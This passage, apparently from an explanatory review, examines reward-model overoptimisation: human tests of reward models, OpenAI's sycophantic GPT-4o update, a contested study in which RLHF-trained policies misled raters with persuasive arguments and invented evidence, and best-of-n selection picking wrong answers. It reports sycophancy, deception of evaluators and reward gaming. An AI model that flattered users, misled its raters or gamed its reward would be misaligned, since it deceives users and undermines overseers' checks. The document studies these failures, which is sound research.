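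This is the best evidence so far on how often optimising a respectable reward model produces something people prefer. The 2026 human tests described earlier, of Alignment-Aware Decoding and of rubric rewards for images, were far smaller, and each mainly compared the researchers' own method with rivals. Frick and colleagues were not promoting any of the nine reward models as their new method, though some of the team had helped to build the two Athene models. But the experiment covers only one starting policy and one training method. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO, which keeps generating new responses as it trains, may be more prone to overoptimisation and may need a reward model with different qualities.

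### Could benchmarks have predicted the vote?

Running this experiment for every new reward model would be expensive, so Frick and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would have predicted the human ranking. They tested the reward models on 16,038 human votes between 20 well-known chat models, and on questions with checkable answers. Their best measures had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ranking. Among these strong reward models, RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with it.

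Plain accuracy on the human votes was the most predictive measure. Scoring reward models on their weakest categories of prompt instead of their average raised the correlation as high as 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak, even if the reward model's average is good.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many combinations of measure and category on the same nine models, so the strongest correlation will look stronger than it is. The table also has clear exceptions. Skywork-8B agreed with voters on hard prompts more often than OffsetBias did (62.4% to 59.1%), but OffsetBias produced the better policy by 24 points.

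Frick and colleagues used each reward model's scores to rank the 20 chat models, then compared that ranking with the one from human votes. How closely the two matched had almost no correlation with the quality of the policies trained later, which is especially relevant to reported results. On hard prompts, Skywork-27B's ranking was the closest of the nine to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Yet this reward model had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and training on its choices produced no improvement.

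Both can be true because averaging a system's scores over many prompts smooths out the reward model's random errors, so a noisy scorer can still put 20 systems in the right order. Picking the best of 16 responses, however, tends to select those the reward model overrates. The team's post therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose one for evaluation. Skywork-27B might make a decent held-out scorer, provided that nobody has optimised the systems it grades against it or a closely related model.

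### The GPT-4o update

Arena votes record which answer a visitor likes at the time. OpenAI relied on a similar signal for the sycophantic GPT-4o update it released in April 2025. According to its May account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

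In both OpenAI's account and Lambert's, good offline evaluations and satisfied users in A/B tests outweighed the expert testers' unease. OpenAI had no deployment test that measured sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI regarded as a safety concern.

The A/B test was a human evaluation, but it wasn't very independent of the training. A thumbs-up and a preference in an A/B test both record that a user liked an answer, so a policy that learned to please users would do well on both. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The expert testers were judging more than whether they liked an answer.

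This one case shows that an update can do well on benchmarks and with test users and still make the model worse. It doesn't show how often this happens, because companies have little reason to publish a post-mortem when an update goes well. It also doesn't show that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data caused the problem, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

### When raters approve of the wrong answer

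Even careful raters pass on their own biases and those of their instructions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they caused such answers by telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, which taught the reward model to favour hedging. Raters working from the same instructions might well have approved of the pumpkin answer.

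In an OpenAI project before the 2020 summarisation study, labellers rated a policy's summaries highly, but the researchers found them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers closely and monitored their work. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Chatbot Arena gives its voters no such training. Frick and colleagues tested a naive baseline based on response length. On hard prompts, it matched 59.8% of human votes, outperforming three of the nine reward models in the table. It picked correct answers over incorrect ones only 46% of the time.

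*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly measured whether training a model can make raters worse at judging its output. This is a different Wen from the one who ran the accuracy experiments described earlier. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. The team trained the question-answering policy twice, once on a reward model built for the task and once on a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

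Thirty-five freelancers and ten students then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. In all three experiments, they approved outputs more often after training, although correctness barely changed.

| Experiment | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after training | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
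|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first experiment, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the policy was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The trained policy argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained policies on true correctness, accuracy improved and the policies misled people far less often.

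These results, if valid, would make human approval a doubtful check on any reward-model gain, but a later team that set out to build on the study found serious problems in its code. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) reports that the reward models for the question task received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the passages given to the policy from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to answer the question. In the new team's runs of the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

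The team then repaired the experiment with the general reward model. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and let the policy reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the new model but hid the passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving both models the passages, but the original decline also depended on the older model or other details of the setup.

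The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either, and the original team called the limited information part of the design. The critics answer that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper mentions neither the missing passages nor the cuts. Their objection is strong for the two question-answering experiments, since a policy that lacks the information to answer has little to learn except persuasion. It is weaker for the programming experiment, where most of the problem descriptions were intact. The experiment's code cut off about a third of them and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics did not retrain the programming policy.

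They also didn't show the repaired policy's answers to people. Their experiment shows that training can improve accuracy when the reward model is given the evidence, but not whether the remaining wrong answers became more persuasive. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the original study shows how strongly this affects ordinary RLHF, where paid annotators supply the labels.

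The original human measurements still stand. The raters had the passage, although the reward model didn't, and they still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers after training. Developers face a milder version of this problem whenever a reward model scores claims it can't verify, such as a citation to an obscure paper. In those cases, a rater with a few minutes may not be able to tell a better answer from a more persuasive one.

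## Tasks where the answer can be checked

School mathematics problems have answer keys, so researchers can check solutions without relying on human raters, who can mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one. An answer key also stays reliable as outputs get stranger, unlike a gold reward model. Researchers can have a policy write n solutions to each problem, let a reward model pick one, and check that solution's final answer against the key, which the reward model never sees. Plotting the average score and the share of correct answers against n then shows whether heavier selection finds better answers or only higher-scoring ones. Kim and colleagues used this design to compare accuracy benchmarks.

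### When best-of-n should stop helping

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combined such tests with a theory of when best-of-n starts to do harm. The theory depends on two quantities. One is the reward model's mean squared error, ε², on the policy's ordinary responses. The other is *coverage*, which describes how readily the policy already produces the good responses that selection is supposed to find. For a target policy π* that gives good responses, the coverage coefficient is

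C = average of π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses drawn from π*.

A larger C means worse coverage. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and the target is the starting policy with its wrong answers removed. If the starting policy is right 5% of the time, the target gives each correct answer 20 times as often as the starting policy does, so C is 20.

In this right-or-wrong case, with scores between 0 and 1 and constants left out, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

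exp(−n/C) + √(n · ε²).

The first term reflects the chance that none of the n samples is good, and it shrinks quickly as n increases. The second term grows, because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely. Very rare responses that the reward model badly overrates hardly affect its average error on ordinary output, but selection can make them common.

With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the sum reaches its minimum of 0.11 at around n = 90. By n = 8,192 it has risen to 0.91, which guarantees almost nothing. These are worst cases, and real reward models may do much better. But the best n depends on C and ε, which vary by prompt and are usually unknown to developers.

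Best-of-n has another weakness when quality comes in degrees and the policy produces some good responses far less often than others. If ε were a thousand times smaller, the smallest shortfall that any method can guarantee would also be about a thousand times smaller, but the smallest that best-of-n can guarantee would be only about a hundred times smaller.

Huang and colleagues therefore propose a more cautious rule, which they call inference-time pessimism. It draws n responses and gives each the weight

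max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where r is the response's score. The rule sets the cut-off λ so that the weights average 1, then accepts responses at random with probabilities proportional to their weights. A response below the cut-off has no chance, and one far above it has a better chance than one just above it, but the top scorer doesn't automatically win. This amounts to the χ² penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tested in training. The strength of selection depends on β, so drawing more samples doesn't keep increasing it.

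### Four reward models and 8,192 samples

The experiments used GSM8K, 512 problems from the harder MATH collection, and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew subsets of up to 8,192. They tested four public reward models: OASST (1.4 billion parameters), Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ArmoRM (8 billion).

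With OASST on GSM8K, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the score kept rising. By n = 8,192, accuracy was 3% to 12% below its starting level for all four policies in the paper's tables. The next table shows the results for one of them, Mistral-7B, as percentage changes from its starting accuracy. Each cell gives the figure for best-of-8,192 first and the figure for the pessimistic rule second.

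| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% / +4% | −2% / +1% | −20% / +10% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% / +25% | +13% / +15% | +47% / +46% |
| Llama-RM | +58% / +57% | +37% / +35% | +133% / +130% |
| ArmoRM | +64% / +53% | +22% / +25% | +102% / +91% |

If a paper had reported only the win rate of best-of-8,192 under the optimised reward model, the figure would have been 99.99% in all twelve cells, barring ties. Yet accuracy fell by a fifth in one cell and more than doubled in two others.

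The tables contain 44 such comparisons across all policies and tasks. Best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy in nine of them, all with OASST, and five of those losses exceed two standard errors. The other three reward models raised accuracy every time, though a few of the gains are within the noise. This is a fairly good record for selection at such a large n. The results also depend heavily on the reward model, and not only on its size, since Llama-RM beat the larger ArmoRM on MATH with every policy tested.

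The pessimistic rule did better than best-of-8,192 in 28 of the 44 comparisons and worse in 15, with one tie. Many of the differences are too small to be statistically clear. The comparison also favoured the new rule, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They report that the two methods perform similarly when n is tuned as well. The rule helped most with OASST. With ArmoRM on GSM8K, it reduced Mistral's gain by about ten points, because caution is a disadvantage when the reward model is right. On one GSM8K problem that the team examined closely, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so best-of-n would always have selected a correct answer if n were large enough.

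### Why the objective changes the verdict

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, which shares an author with the 2025 paper, disputes the conclusion that best-of-n is a poor method. It proves that a well-chosen n makes best-of-n nearly optimal for win rate, as judged by people's true preferences rather than the optimised reward model.

The two papers disagree because win rates don't measure the size of each win. Suppose a typical response from the starting policy is worth 1 point. Policy A always gives a response worth 2 points, which beats 90% of the starting policy's responses. Policy B gives a response worth 100 points one time in ten and a typical response otherwise. B averages 10.9 points and A averages 2, but B's win rate against the starting policy is only 55%, while A's is 90%.

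The 2025 proof that best-of-n is suboptimal relies on cases like B, in which the reward model is wrong about a few rare responses with very large values. Missing those responses greatly lowers the average value but hardly affects the win rate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality* argues that win rate is the more natural goal for chat, because people supply only comparisons, and a comparison can't show that a response is worth 100 points.

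That argument is more persuasive for rare excellent responses than for rare harmful ones. If a policy starts giving dangerous advice on one prompt in a hundred, its win rate falls by at most one percentage point. For safety, the severity of those rare failures matters a great deal, even if it is hard to measure.

Nor does the favourable result remove overoptimisation. The paper's bound on the loss in win rate includes the term

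n · e · log(1/e),

where e is the share of ordinary pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. If e is a quarter, and constants are left out, this term passes 1 at n = 3, so the theorem promises nothing about reward models of the usual accuracy. The paper's remedy is to pick at random from a fixed top fraction of the samples. Choosing among the best 100 of 1,600, for instance, applies roughly the pressure of best-of-16, and drawing more samples only locates the cut-off more precisely.

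Experiments with answer keys can't settle the dispute. When answers are only right or wrong and ties count as half a win, a policy with accuracy a has a win rate of ½ + (a − b)/2 against one with accuracy b, so accuracy and win rate always rank policies the same way. Huang and colleagues give a related reason why best-of-n did well in their tests, which is that all correct answers count equally and coverage is as even as it can be. They expect different results with finer grading, such as checking every step of a proof. They also tried general instructions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to tell the methods apart.

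### How wrong answers come to win

A reward model can prefer correct answers on average and still choose wrong ones from a large sample. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of n is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Wrong answers that score lower on average but vary more will therefore catch up at about

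n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, the turning point is about 23 samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3, it is about 260. Small differences in spread, which ordinary accuracy figures don't report, can thus decide whether 100 samples are safe.

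The same analysis partly explains why accuracy benchmarks are weak. Pairwise accuracy measures how often the reward model scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Going from one sample to two helps whenever that happens more than half the time. The result at n = 1,000 depends on the extreme scores, which comparisons of random pairs rarely include.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a policy, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They used six reward models from the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. Correct answers scored higher on average in about 89% of pairs, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Accuracy kept improving in some settings, levelled off in others, and rose and then fell in others. This fits the earlier theoretical example in which poor responses win because their scores are erratic,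 and it can happen without a policy that tries to deceive its grader.

They also propose a rule for stopping early that needs no answer key. It fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops once it estimates that the number of samples has passed n*. For RAMO, the reward model with the most frequent declines, the rule used fewer samples than ordinary best-of-n and improved accuracy where best-of-n got worse. Its weakness is that it assumes the higher-scoring group is the correct one. This assumption fails in the remaining 11% of cases and would be hard to check in chat.

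*AgentV-RL* (2026) reports results for two reward models on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance problems. With Math-Shepherd selecting the answers, accuracy fell from 43.1% with 32 samples to 41.4% with 64 and 39.3% with 128. With a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, it rose from 50.9% to 51.4% and 54.3% over the same sample sizes.

Combining several scorers helps in some domains and not in others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using verdicts from eight language-model judges and 19 reward models. Picking the answer with the highest combined score reached 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, depending on whether there were 4 or 64 candidates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method reached about 43%. Accuracy there was higher, at 46% to 49%, when a single judge assessed each candidate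 and an answer it accepted was submitted.

Judges also shared mistakes, as the earlier evidence on correlated scorers suggests. A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the extra calls raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

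Poor selection greatly reduces accuracy because the samples often include a correct answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that the chance of at least one correct answer among the samples eventually passed 95%, while accuracy with selection by majority vote or reward model levelled off before 100 samples. In Iyengar's analysis of Llama-3-8B on MATH, the chance of at least one correct answer was 98%, while majority voting was right about 43% of the time.

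### Checking the checker

A score on a checkable task is only as reliable as the program that checks the answers. Code is usually checked with a set of tests, and a wrong program can pass them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that these false passes limit accuracy, however many programs a model writes. When a false pass carries a high penalty, they find that the best number of attempts is often below ten. Iyengar took programs that had passed HumanEval's original tests and checked them against a stricter set. The share of wrong programs that had passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Comparing a weak and a strong policy on the original tests would therefore favor the strong one.

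When a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong if the policy rarely solves the problem. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 8% of accepted answers are wrong if the policy solves the problem 10% of the time, and about 91% are wrong if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes this point about solutions that pass only after many attempts. Best-of-n experiments with thousands of samples contain many such solutions, so their gains on the hardest problems need the most careful checking.

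Even the method used to extract the final answer can change a result. A small 2026 experiment used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 100 GSM8K problems. One run rewarded the model when the last number in its response was correct. Accuracy by that measure rose from 26.5% to 32.5% with random sampling. With greedy decoding and another language model identifying the final answers, the trained model scored 32% and the untrained model scored 46%.

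A second run counted only answers inside a special tag. By that measure, accuracy rose from 10% to 27%, but the share of responses using the tag also rose, from 42% to 89%. Counting the last number in each response instead gave an accuracy of 28.2%, barely above the untrained model's. A third run rewarded only the tag, and tag use rose to 100% while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. The experiment used one random seed, and the test with greedy decoding had just 50 problems, so the drop from 46% to 32% amounts to seven answers and could be partly chance. These results are a good reason to report the extractor and decoding method, but they are weak evidence about which extractor makes the best reward.

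### What has no answer key

When the checking is sound, a gain in accuracy is about the strongest evidence available on reward models, because it doesn't depend on a rater's taste and a confident tone can't inflate it. If a reward model picks more correct answers from the same pool of samples, its selection has improved the answers by that measure. A fall in accuracy while the reward-model score rises is equally hard to dismiss, because it can't be attributed to an evaluator undervaluing good answers.

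Most of what alignment papers claim to improve has no answer that can be checked. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that only a few domains have a checker that can certify an answer. There is no answer key for whether a reply to a grieving user was kind, or whether refusing an ambiguous request was prudent. A reward model might judge algebra badly and such replies well, or the reverse, so neither good nor bad results on mathematics carry over to these replies without further evidence.

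Honesty can be partly checked. Researchers can compare a policy's stated confidence with how often it is right, as Lamparth and colleagues did on trivia questions. But they can't tell from an answer key whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning, or whether the policy left out a fact the user needed.
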